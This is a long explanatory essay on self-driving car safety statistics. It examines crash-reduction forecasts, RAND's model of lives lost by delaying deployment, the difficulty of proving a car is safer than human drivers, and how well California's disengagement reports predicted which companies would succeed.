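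A second figure came from the consulting firm McKinsey in 2015. *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world* supposed that self-driving cars and advanced driver assistance would together cut crashes by "up to 90 percent", which would have saved about $190 billion of the $212 billion that crashes cost the American economy in 2012. McKinsey gave no source for the 90% and did not estimate how many lives would be saved. It thought fully self-driving cars were unlikely to be on public roads by 2020–22 and expected the large safety gains around the middle of the century.

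Reporters simplified McKinsey's forecast in different ways. The Reuters story *Self-driving cars could generate billions in revenue* (Lienert, 2015) kept the condition of "widespread adoption" but dropped "up to" and the contribution of driver assistance. CBS News' *How many industries will self-driving cars disrupt?* kept "up to" and mentioned that McKinsey was looking as far ahead as 2050.

The Atlantic then used the percentage to estimate how many lives would be saved. In its calculation, which ScienceAlert reproduces, 90% of the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 gives 29,447 lives saved a year, or nearly 300,000 in a decade. This treats "up to 90%" fewer crashes as exactly 90% fewer deaths. Fagnant and Kockelman had also assumed 90% fewer crashes per car, but deaths fell by only about 67% in their most optimistic scenario.

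The Atlantic's article, which Nextgov republished as *Self-Driving Cars Could Save 300,000 Lives Per Decade in America* (2015), opened with the condition that the cars deliver on their promise to eliminate most fatal crashes. The headline omitted that condition, and readers could easily take "per decade" to mean the next decade rather than one after 2050. Brown's *Self-Driving Cars Will Dent the $871 Billion Cost of Car Wrecks*, which covered a marketing agency's report, made the benefits sound nearer. He wrote that the technology could stop 90% of accidents "over the coming years" and save almost 300,000 lives per decade.

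In June 2017 the chipmaker Intel announced a forecast that self-driving vehicles could "conservatively" save 585,000 lives from 2035 to 2045. Strategy Analytics (2017), the consultancy that worked on it, defined these as Level 5 vehicles, which still do not exist. Intel did not state in the announcement what share of driving they would have to do. However, the total is modest if it covers the whole world, as it seems to. Vision Systems Design's *Intel* quotes the report's figure of about 1.3 million road deaths a year, so 585,000 lives would be about 4.5% of the deaths over ten years. If the cars prevented 90% of deaths per mile, they would need to drive about 5% of the world's miles on average over the decade. It is too early to score the forecast, but it has a deadline and is far less extreme than the claims in the press.

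American officials mostly repeated the 94% figure rather than a number of lives saved. In July 2017, NHTSA's Jack Danielson told a House committee that "over 90 percent of serious crashes are due to human choice and error", as Streetsblog reported. NHTSA used a similar line on its website to promote automated vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the federal transport department under Elaine Chao did the same. All of them left out NHTSA's warning about causes. They also described the crashes in the survey as "serious", though many hurt no driver.

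Meanwhile, NHTSA's statisticians had strengthened the warning in *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), a revision of the 2015 summary. They added a section on the survey's limits and repeated that the survey did not show causes. NHTSA's website still carried the misleading wording in January 2022. That month Jennifer Homendy, head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, publicly asked NHTSA to remove it, and the agency agreed to update the site.

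Homendy objected that the number "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including those who design roads and regulate cars. In Streetsblog's *It Ain't 94 Percent* (2022), she said that her investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the driver. People did use the statistic in the way she feared. One person who considered vehicle inspections useless supported a bill on them by telling Maine's legislature that drivers caused 94% of accidents and attaching NHTSA's summary. The survey could not show whether inspections were useful, because its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

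### How many crashes would self-driving cars avoid?

In 2020 researchers at IIHS, which American insurers fund, went back to the same survey to ask which crashes self-driving cars would actually prevent. They reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' errors into five types, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains:

- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to see a hazard in time
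- predicting, such as misjudging another car's speed
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as swerving badly to avoid a collision
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with perfect sensors and software that never malfunctioned. They assumed that these cars would prevent crashes due only to perception errors (23% of the total) and crashes involving an incapacitated driver (another 10%), or about a third of all crashes. The rest might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people. Planning and deciding errors alone contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

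Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a group of self-driving companies and researchers, rejected this assumption. Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) reports that PAVE argued the cars would also avoid other kinds of error, and put the avoidable share of crashes at 72%. PAVE called the IIHS study "fundamentally speculative", carsales reported. Adding the 40% of crashes that involved planning errors to IIHS's third gives a total close to PAVE's 72%, which suggests that the two sides disagreed less about the crashes than about how companies would program the cars.

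PAVE had a good point, since companies can program a car to obey the speed limit and keep its distance. But IIHS had not claimed that two-thirds of crashes were unavoidable. Its researchers wrote that avoiding them would require designers to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for instance by making cars slow down where there are many pedestrians. Their estimate of one-third is also conditional, and headlines such as Reuters' left out the condition, as others had left out Fagnant and Kockelman's.

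The one-third figure may also be too low for deaths. The survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., and incapacitation accounted for only 10% of the crashes IIHS studied. In Fagnant and Kockelman's figures, alcohol was involved in 31% of fatal crashes. Alcohol did not necessarily cause all of those crashes, but it cannot impair a self-driving car, so such cars would probably prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes in general.

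IIHS's argument also implies that forecasts shouldn't multiply adoption by safety as if the two were independent. Passengers may prefer a faster ride to a more cautious one, so a company that makes its cars safer may attract fewer riders and replace fewer human-driven miles. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that safety and adoption would rise together.

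## How did RAND calculate the cost of waiting for safer cars?

Fagnant and Kockelman did not put dates on their estimates. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, did, and it is the most developed attempt to count the lives lost by delaying self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves projected American road deaths year by year under one lenient safety rule and two strict ones, and attributed the extra deaths under the strict rules to waiting. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. This result depends on the assumptions that the cars keep getting safer once people use them widely, that only the law delays their launch, and that no early crash turns the public against them.

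Officials were worried about delay before RAND published its study. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars, as quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) reports that, according to Kalra, the research began because policymakers often asked her how safe the cars had to be.

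### How the model works

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user of the model has to supply:

- how fast driving would grow without self-driving cars
- how much safer human-driven cars would become
- when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly they spread and how far
- how much they change the amount people travel
- how safe they are at launch, and how that changes over time
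- whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements

The model does not predict any of these. It gives the number of deaths each year, with and without self-driving cars, if the user's guesses are right. Stripped of detail, the calculation for one year is:

deaths = miles driven × [(1 − adoption share) × human death rate + adoption share × self-driving death rate]

This is the earlier formula for lives saved, rearranged to count the deaths that remain:

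deaths = deaths without self-driving cars × (1 − adoption share × reduction in deaths per mile)

According to an earlier RAND report, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 32,700 deaths. If, for example, self-driving cars had driven 20% of those miles at half the death rate, they would have covered 600 billion miles, with about 3,300 deaths. Human drivers would have covered the other 2.4 trillion miles, with about 26,200 deaths. The total would have been about 29,400 deaths, saving 3,300 lives.

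| Stage | Adoption share | Safer than human drivers by | Deaths in the year | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after launch | 1% | 10% | 32,700 | 33 |
| Partway through | 20% | 50% | 29,400 | 3,300 |
| Near the end | 80% | 90% | 9,200 | 23,500 |

The cars save about 700 times as many lives in a year near the end as in a year just after launch, so their safety on the first day has little direct effect on the total.

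The other inputs can change these figures a lot. In the middle row, the extra deaths would cancel out the lives saved if cheap, easy travel led people to drive 11% more. Just after launch, 0.1% more driving would be enough. Safer human-driven cars would also leave fewer lives for self-driving cars to save. If automatic braking and similar features halved the human death rate by the final stage, self-driving cars that were still 90% safer than the drivers of 2013 would save about 10,500 lives a year instead of 23,500. Upgrades matter because people keep cars for many years. If half of all self-driving miles were in old cars that were still only 10% safer and half were in new ones that were 90% safer, the fleet would be only 50% safer on average.

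### Three rules and 500 futures

Kalra and Groves compared three rules for when companies could sell self-driving cars to the public, which they named Improve10, Improve75 and Improve90 (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, 2017). Improve10 allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. Improve75 and Improve90 delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

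Improve10 saved more lives than either strict rule in nearly all the futures over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. The policies saved similar numbers of lives only when the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

The 500 futures are combinations of inputs that the researchers chose, and nobody knows how likely each one is, so a result that holds in all of them is less certain than it sounds. The futures also share the same structure, which has no input for a public backlash. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets people build their own futures, describes the forces involved as "deeply uncertain".

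Some later writers left out RAND's conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) cites RAND for the claim that introducing cars 10% safer than a typical driver could prevent about 600,000 American deaths in 35 years. At 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the 2016 level, a 10% improvement alone would save about 130,000 lives in that time, even if the cars drove every mile from the first day. Most of the 600,000 must come from later improvements, which the paper does not mention.

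### Launching in 2020 or in 2040

RAND illustrated the argument with two of the futures. In both, consumers buy the cars, and the launch dates differ only because of regulation.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | At launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
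| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the safer cars faster, so these cars account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years instead of 40.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar result. It assumes that 37,000 people a year would die without self-driving cars, and that adoption and safety each rise in a straight line to RAND's figures. The early launch then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, nearly twice the late launch's total of about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, probably because RAND expected Americans to drive more.

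The simple version also makes it easier to see when the extra deaths from waiting occur. Only about 110,000 of the 380,000 occur before 2040. The other 270,000 occur after the safer cars go on sale, because the early cars would already have been driving 40% of all miles by then, while the safer cars start from zero.

Kalra explained the savings differently. She said "a huge amount" came from reaching 90% safer years earlier, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives*. That may be true of many of the 500 futures, but the earlier improvement accounts for only a small part of the savings in this one. If the early cars had become 90% safer in 2040 instead of 2035, the simple calculation's estimate of 780,000 lives saved would fall by fewer than 20,000.

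### What would change the result

The same simple calculation can test the assumptions one at a time. These are rough figures, not RAND's own results.

| Case | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Launch in 2020, 90% safer only by 2070 | 550,000 |
| Launch in 2020, never more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Launch in 2020, off the roads from 2025 to 2045, then 90% safer | 280,000 |
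| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer, 80% of miles by 2070 | 400,000 |
| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer, 80% of miles by 2050 | 670,000 |

Launching early saves more lives than waiting even if the cars take 50 years to become 90% safer, but far fewer if they never improve. Kalra and Groves had reason to expect improvement, because developers learn from the unusual situations their cars encounter, and a large fleet encounters more of them. Groves thought that developers could make cars safer than the average driver with existing methods, but that near-perfection might be extremely hard to reach without wide use, according to HealthDay's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). If he was right, a rule that demanded near-perfection could keep the cars off the road indefinitely, because developers would need experience from wide use to meet it.

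Waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths if testing alone could make the cars safe enough. Suppose testing could make them 90% safer by 2025. A strict rule would then delay the launch by only five years, and if adoption were faster after a late launch, as RAND assumed, either policy would save about 800,000 lives by 2070. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a company can learn from test cars and simulators.

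Companies must also want to keep improving their cars. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, suggested that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as regulators required. A lenient rule could then leave the country with cars that stayed 10% safer, while a strict one could push companies to do better. Users can account for this in the model's inputs, but they will miss the effect if they enter the same steady improvement after every launch.

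In RAND's example, the cars are ready in 2020 but a rule bans their sale until 2040. A lenient rule saves nobody if companies can't yet build a car that is 10% safer than a human driver and works in enough places to sell, and no company was selling such a car in 2020. A company may also wait longer than the law requires because it fears lawsuits, since a jury will hear from the victim of a crash but not from the people the cars would save later. A rule is responsible for all 520,000 deaths only if it causes the whole delay.

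The death toll from waiting also depends on how quickly people adopt the cars after a late launch. If buyers in 2040 trusted the proven cars enough that the cars drove 80% of all miles within ten years, waiting would lead to about 110,000 additional deaths in the simple calculation, instead of 380,000.

**Backlash.** Kalra said that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, perhaps causing the greatest loss of life of all. Groves told the San Francisco Chronicle that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". In the table, a 20-year ban starting in 2025 makes early launch worse than waiting. But if early launch saves 780,000 lives without a ban and 280,000 with one, it saves more on average than the 400,000 saved by waiting unless the chance of a ban is above about 76%. If a backlash ended the technology for good, the break-even chance would be about 49%. Both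 percentages assume that waiting would remove the risk of a backlash and be certain to produce the safer cars.

A shorter delay is easier to defend. Waiting 20 years leads to about 19,000 extra deaths per year of delay in the simple calculation, while a 20-year ban leads to about 500,000 in total. One more year of testing would therefore be justified if it cut the chance of a ban by about four percentage points. This is a good argument for Kalra's view that the right answer is "probably somewhere in between" cars just better than average and nearly perfect ones. The full report also suggested that a middle ground might save the most lives, and warned that a standard just above the average driver might be too permissive for a public that expects more of machines. The headlines about half a million lives gave little indication that the researchers preferred a compromise.

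### A more aggressive version of the argument

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, took similar reasoning further in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He estimated that each year of delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more American deaths. He assumed that a year's delay at the start would push back every later stage by about a year, so the country would lose a year in which the cars are safe and almost everyone uses them.

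In his example, a company tests a terrible car that kills one person every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. Over 100 million miles, it kills 100 people. The mature car that follows kills one person every 500 million miles. Over a trillion miles a year, that is 2,000 deaths, compared with 12,500 for human drivers. If the reckless testing made the mature car arrive a year sooner, it would save 10,500 lives, compared with the 100 lost in testing. Even with a 1% chance of gaining that year, the testing would save more lives on average than it took.

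The same arithmetic also supports caution. A 1% chance that deaths in testing led to a 20-year freeze would add 2,100 deaths on average, 21 times as many as the testing itself caused. Templeton recognised the danger of backlash and recommended "reasonable prudence", including safety drivers. He also admitted that if nobody ever made a car safer than a human driver, people would have died in testing for nothing. RAND's Improve10 rule avoids the worst of these risks because it requires the cars to be safer than human drivers before the public can buy them.

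### What the critics said

In the HealthDay article, Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative". He said it was too early to know when the technology would come into common use, and he expected human error to remain the biggest risk on the road for decades. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the statistical arguments made "good sense" but said people's tolerance for machine error would also affect the decision. Martin's criticism is fair if someone uses the 1.1 million figure as a forecast. It weakens the comparison between early and late launch less, because slow adoption reduces the savings from both.

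A few months before RAND's report, Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, argued that claims of a large fall in deaths were "simply speculation" and that mixing self-driving cars with ordinary traffic would create new dangers. Groves acknowledged that RAND's model did not cover one such danger, terrorists hacking the cars. An attack or a faulty software update could affect thousands of cars on the same day, so a fleet might be 10% safer for years and then lose the whole benefit at once.

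The assumption that the cars will become 90% safer is also questionable. Like many officials, RAND cited the claim that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues argued that self-driving cars would probably prevent crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but might not avoid many crashes for which no driver was directly responsible. They warned that putting the cars on the road without proper assessment could increase crashes.

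Other critics objected to adding all deaths together. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit by a speeding car on a school crossing. RAND's formula would count this as 30,000 lives saved. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that fewer deaths overall should be only one of several requirements. Another should be that no group, such as pedestrians, faces a substantially higher risk than before.

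Kalra compared self-driving cars to new human drivers, whom society lets on the road before they are good because they need practice. But Koopman's essay points out that teenagers are a small share of drivers and most improve within a few years, whereas a company could fill a city with cars that all drove like 18-year-olds. The analogy would also justify a lower standard than the one RAND tested, since cars under Improve10 already have to be better than the average adult driver.

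Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, discussed the ethics of shifting risk between present and future road users in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025). If the cars are 10% safer at launch, people today also gain on average, so there is little conflict between the generations. But their interests conflict if the cars turn out to be more dangerous than regulators believed, because today's road users would die for improvements that mostly help others.

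RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had been a principal engineer on Google's project. It said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed and funded by RAND itself. The connection is a reason to check the report's inputs carefully, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Can anyone tell when a car is 10% safer?

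All three rules require regulators to know how safe a car is before the public can buy it. When asked how they would know, Kalra gave what she called "an unsatisfying answer", that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate a car's safety. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, raised the same problem and questioned whether anyone both credible and influential would recognise when the cars became safer than human drivers.

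Road deaths are too rare for testing to establish whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. If a fleet really was 10% safer, it would have to drive roughly 25 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this in a standard statistical test based on deaths alone.

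The earlier RAND report calculated that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In a 2025 email exchange with Strigini, the software engineer Derek Jones called this "silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini replied that the calculation was about what regulators can know before they allow mass use. Jones's example doesn't address that, because a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already launched.

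It is easier to show that a car is safer than human drivers if it meets a strict rule. A car that is 90% safer has a good chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, which would let its makers show fairly soon that it is safer than human drivers, though not that it is exactly 90% safer. A car that is only 10% safer would usually have several deaths over the same distance, so regulators using Improve10 would have to rely on less serious crashes, simulations or other indirect evidence. They could easily make a mistake and approve a car that was 10% more dangerous than human drivers.

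Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* treats RAND's result as the strongest objection to requiring a tenfold improvement, the same standard as Improve90. It also offers regulators a practical way to choose a threshold, which is probably well set if some companies' systems can pass and others can't. This still requires a test that separates good systems from bad ones.

Kalra had suggested a way around the problem in testimony to Congress in February 2017, which RAND published. Regulators could increase the public's exposure to the cars gradually, as the cars met stricter safety criteria. A small fleet can do only limited harm if the first judgement is wrong, and the miles it drives provide evidence for the next decision. This would save fewer lives than a full early launch, but regulators would not have to settle the whole question before the first car went on sale.

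## Did disengagement reports predict which companies would succeed?

From 2014 to 2026, California made companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads report their disengagements, the times when the driver or the car switched off the self-driving mode because it had failed or because safety required it. Journalists and analysts used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The rankings separated serious developers from beginners fairly well, but they predicted poorly which of the leaders would succeed. In 2022 Cruise drove more than five times as far per disengagement as Waymo, but within a year California had suspended Cruise's permits.

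The leading companies had questioned the value of disengagement figures for years. People kept using them because, as Claims Journal (2020) pointed out, the American public had no other standardised measure of the technology.

### What California counted

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement. A deactivation counted if the technology had failed, or if safe driving required the test driver to take over immediately. In a driverless car, it counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. Switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) calls every switch-off a disengagement, so its disengagements are not comparable with California's.

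The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists private roads, other states, simulation, systems below Level 3, and any service under a deployment permit as exclusions. A deployment permit lets a company offer its cars to the public outside a testing programme.

These gaps mattered most for the most advanced companies. Waymo drove about six million miles on public roads in 2018, but only 1.2 million of them in California. Later, the reports also left out most of its Californian driving, because that driving was for its taxi service. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies combined reported only about 23 million test miles for the three years to November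 2025, so more than half of Waymo's driving must have been missing from the reports.

Tesla was missing from the 2020 disengagement reports. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, explains that Tesla did not have to report on its "Full Self-Driving" system because it was only Level 2. Anyone who used the rankings to predict which companies would run robotaxis would have had no score for Tesla, which now runs driverless taxis in seven cities.

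### Waymo and Cruise, year by year

Waymo's early record looked like steady progress. Its cars drove about 1,200 miles per disengagement in 2015, 5,595 in 2017 and 11,017 in 2018. The table shows the figures for later reporting years, which end in November.

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
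| 2021 | About 7,900 | About 41,700 |
| 2022 | 17,060 | About 95,900 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements reported |

Published accounts of these figures disagree. An article on techyes says that Waymo had 292 disengagements in 2021, or one every 7,200 miles, but its own rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles works out at about one every 7,900. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) contains a larger error. It cites the state's reports for 2020 to 2023 and says Waymo improved from about 30,000 miles per disengagement to about 60,000, but the figure fell from 29,945 to 17,311. The paper then uses the 60,000 to estimate that, without human intervention, Waymo would have a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. With the correct figure, the same method gives one every 220,000 to 870,000 miles.

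### How the 2022 ranking turned out

Luck probably doesn't explain Cruise's lead over Waymo in 2022, even though Cruise's figure was based on only nine disengagements in 863,111 miles. A standard 95% confidence interval for Cruise's true average runs from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement, and even the bottom of that range is three times Waymo's figure.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Will Soon Be Safer Than Humans, Some Already Are* (12 September 2023), the market-research firm IDTechEx used the same nine events to compare Cruise with human drivers. It assumed that people drive about 200,000 miles between collisions, which made Cruise "nearly 50% as safe as humans". It then removed four disengagements that it blamed on other drivers, and the score rose to 85%.

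But the article also reported that Cruise's driverless cars had been in 15 collisions in 590,000 miles, or one about every 40,000 miles, five times the human rate IDTechEx had assumed. IDTechEx called miles per disengagement "only a proxy" and concluded that robotaxis were not yet as safe as human drivers. Three weeks after the article, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's permits the same month.

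Cruise reported no disengagements for the reporting year in which this happened. Its cars had driven 583,624 miles with a safety driver and more than two million without one, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). AutoX and Mercedes-Benz also reported none. The Robot Report could not explain the zeros and warned that they did not necessarily mean the systems had never disengaged.

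The 2021 ranking was no better as a forecast. AutoX, Cruise and DiDi took the top three places, and Waymo came seventh. Waymo, which now has the largest American fleet, had ranked first in 2020, but a forecaster would have needed to know in advance to trust the 2020 ranking over the 2021 one.

### Why the scores misled

Each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Companies told safety drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and drivers initiated 89% of the disengagements reported in 2022. After a driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise, and didn't report the event if nothing bad would have happened.

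That is a reasonable reading of the law, which covers only takeovers needed for safety. But it makes the score depend heavily on the simulation. Suppose safety drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. A company that reports every takeover scores 1,000 miles per disengagement, while a company with identical cars that excludes 95 of the takeovers based on simulations scores 20,000.

At the other extreme, Bosch reported 625 disengagements in 942 miles, or about one every 1.5 miles, in the first round of reports in January 2016. According to ITS International's *autonomous car data released*, Bosch described all of them as planned tests.

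Outsiders could do little to check these choices because the descriptions were repetitive. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports. It also cites researchers who tried to turn earlier reports into virtual driving tests and found that many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened.

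The count also ignored severity, so a failure that led to a crash counted the same as a cautious driver braking a moment early. In October 2021, for example, a software error involving rounded numbers shut down the self-driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds.

**Harder roads.** A company's miles per disengagement could fall when it moved to a more difficult place, even if its software was improving. Waymo increased its Californian testing from about 629,000 miles in 2020 to 2.3 million in 2021, with much more of it in San Francisco. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) suggested that the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians explained Waymo's lower score, while Waymo attributed it to a new vehicle. The average could have fallen without any decline on the old routes. If Waymo had repeated its 2020 results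 over 629,000 of its 2021 miles, the other 1.7 million would have had 271 disengagements, or one every 6,200 miles. California's regulators let Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco, with a safety driver, soon after its worst score in years.

Waymo had warned about this effect when its numbers were good. In its post on the 2018 results, it wrote that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory and were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to solve. It also presented its falling rate as a sign that the cars were improving. Two years later, Waymo said the figures had "limited value", although it had just ranked first. Cruise also called the reports misleading, yet promoted a tenfold improvement in its own score.

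Some companies ranked highly in 2021 after driving short distances. AutoX came first in miles per disengagement, with one disengagement in 50,100 miles, and DiDi came third, with one in about 41,000. A second disengagement would have halved either company's score. Because AutoX had only one, its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 9,000 to about 2 million miles per disengagement.

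### Extrapolating the trend

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explained why it could be dangerous to assume that a disengagement rate which had improved for years would keep improving. Disengagements depend on the safety driver as well as the software. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, while inattentive ones miss hazards, which may not cause a crash. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch the road less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss more of the car's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also warned that publishing the rate gave companies a reason to improve the rate instead of safety.

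They also objected that a long record of improvement does not guarantee that the latest software update is an improvement. An update can make a car much more dangerous, and a model based on past results will not show this until the next failure. Regulators need to know whether the current version is safe, but the trend provides less evidence about that version than about any earlier one.

They did think the trend was useful for planning tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), they had fitted eight reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which covered 528 disengagements. Such models assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to fix, so failures gradually become rarer. The best models put the median distance to Waymo's next disengagement at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. That fits the 2018 average of 11,017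 miles between disengagements, because the median gap between random events is about 70% of the average. But a model fitted to those years could not have predicted Waymo's move into San Francisco.

In August 2021, IDTechEx made the kind of forecast that Zhao and colleagues had warned against. Its *Why Driving Will be Outlawed by 2050* started from about 30,000 miles per disengagement for the leading companies and assumed that the figure would double every year. It concluded that self-driving cars would match or exceed human safety by 2024, could drive all of America's three trillion miles a year without a disengagement by 2046, and could handle the world's transport with fewer than one collision a year by 2050.

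The arithmetic is correct, since three trillion is 100 million times 30,000, which takes between 26 and 27 doublings. But it assumes that progress would continue at the same pace for a quarter of a century, through every new city and kind of weather. That assumption failed almost immediately. In March 2022 IDTechEx reported that the average for the top three companies had grown by only half in 2021. Doubling every year from 30,000 would have brought the average to 240,000 miles per disengagement by 2023. The best three companies that reported any disengagements that year averaged about 72,000: Zoox with 177,602, WeRide with 21,191 and Waymo with 17,311. Zoox's figure, which raised the average most, was based on four disengagements.

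### What the reports could show

Very large gaps between companies' disengagement rates were informative. In 2020 Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement, Apple 145, Mercedes 26 and Toyota about 2. Different reporting rules might explain a tenfold or twentyfold gap, but probably not the more than 10,000-fold gap between Waymo and Toyota.

The 2020 table was also fairly good at identifying which companies were ready to test without a safety driver. Six companies had permission to do so in early 2024: Apollo, AutoX, Nuro, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. Apollo was not in the table, but the other five were all in the top ten of its 29 companies. So was Cruise, which had held a permit until it was suspended. California was already issuing these permits in 2020, so the table partly reflected progress that regulators had recognised. It still would have helped an investor rule out most of the field,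 but it was much less help in choosing among the top ten. Waymo ranked first, with 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Zoox ranked tenth, with 1,627. Both are still operating, but Cruise, which ranked second, has closed.

Khan and colleagues used the 2022 and 2023 reports to study what caused disengagements. They found that the most common problem was predicting what other road users would do, at 24% of the disengagements with a known cause. Planning the car's own movements came next, at 21%. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so these percentages are better evidence of the problems Apple's cars had than of those Waymo's had.

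### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 California stopped requiring disengagement reports. Companies now send the state monthly and quarterly reports on more specific events, and their type of permit determines which reports they must file.

| Measure | What counts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over | Testing with a safety driver; deployment |
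| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely | Driverless testing; deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), slowing by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | All testing |
| Distance | Total miles driven | All testing; deployment |
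| Crashes | Crashes that companies must report under the federal Standing General Order | All testing; deployment |

Police can also issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous.

The new rules fix some of the old problems. They cover commercial service, so a company no longer drops out of the data when it moves beyond testing, and they require companies to report the mileage needed to turn counts into rates. The braking rule also leaves companies less room for interpretation because it sets numerical thresholds for events a car can record. California had reason to track hard braking, since 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But the braking rule does not apply to commercial service or to streets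 with speed limits below 35 mph.

Immobilisations may be harder to count, because the new definition excludes a car that blocks a street and later drives away by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The State Assembly's paper uses the incident to show why the state needs these reports, but it also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so many of those stops might never appear in the figures.

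## How safe have driverless cars been on public roads?

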